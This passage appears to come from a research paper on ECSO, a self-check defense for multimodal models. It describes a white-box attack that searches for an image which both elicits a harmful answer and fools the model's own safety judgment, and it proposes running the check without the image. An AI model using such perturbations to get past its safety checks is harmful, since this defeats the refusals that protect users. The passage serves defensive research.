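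Perturbations could also weaken ECSO's protection of refusals. By default, the model judges its own answer with the image included in its input. A white-box attacker could search for a picture that both produces a harmful answer and makes the model judge that answer safe. Running the self-check without the image would block this attack, and the models judged their answers about equally well either way.
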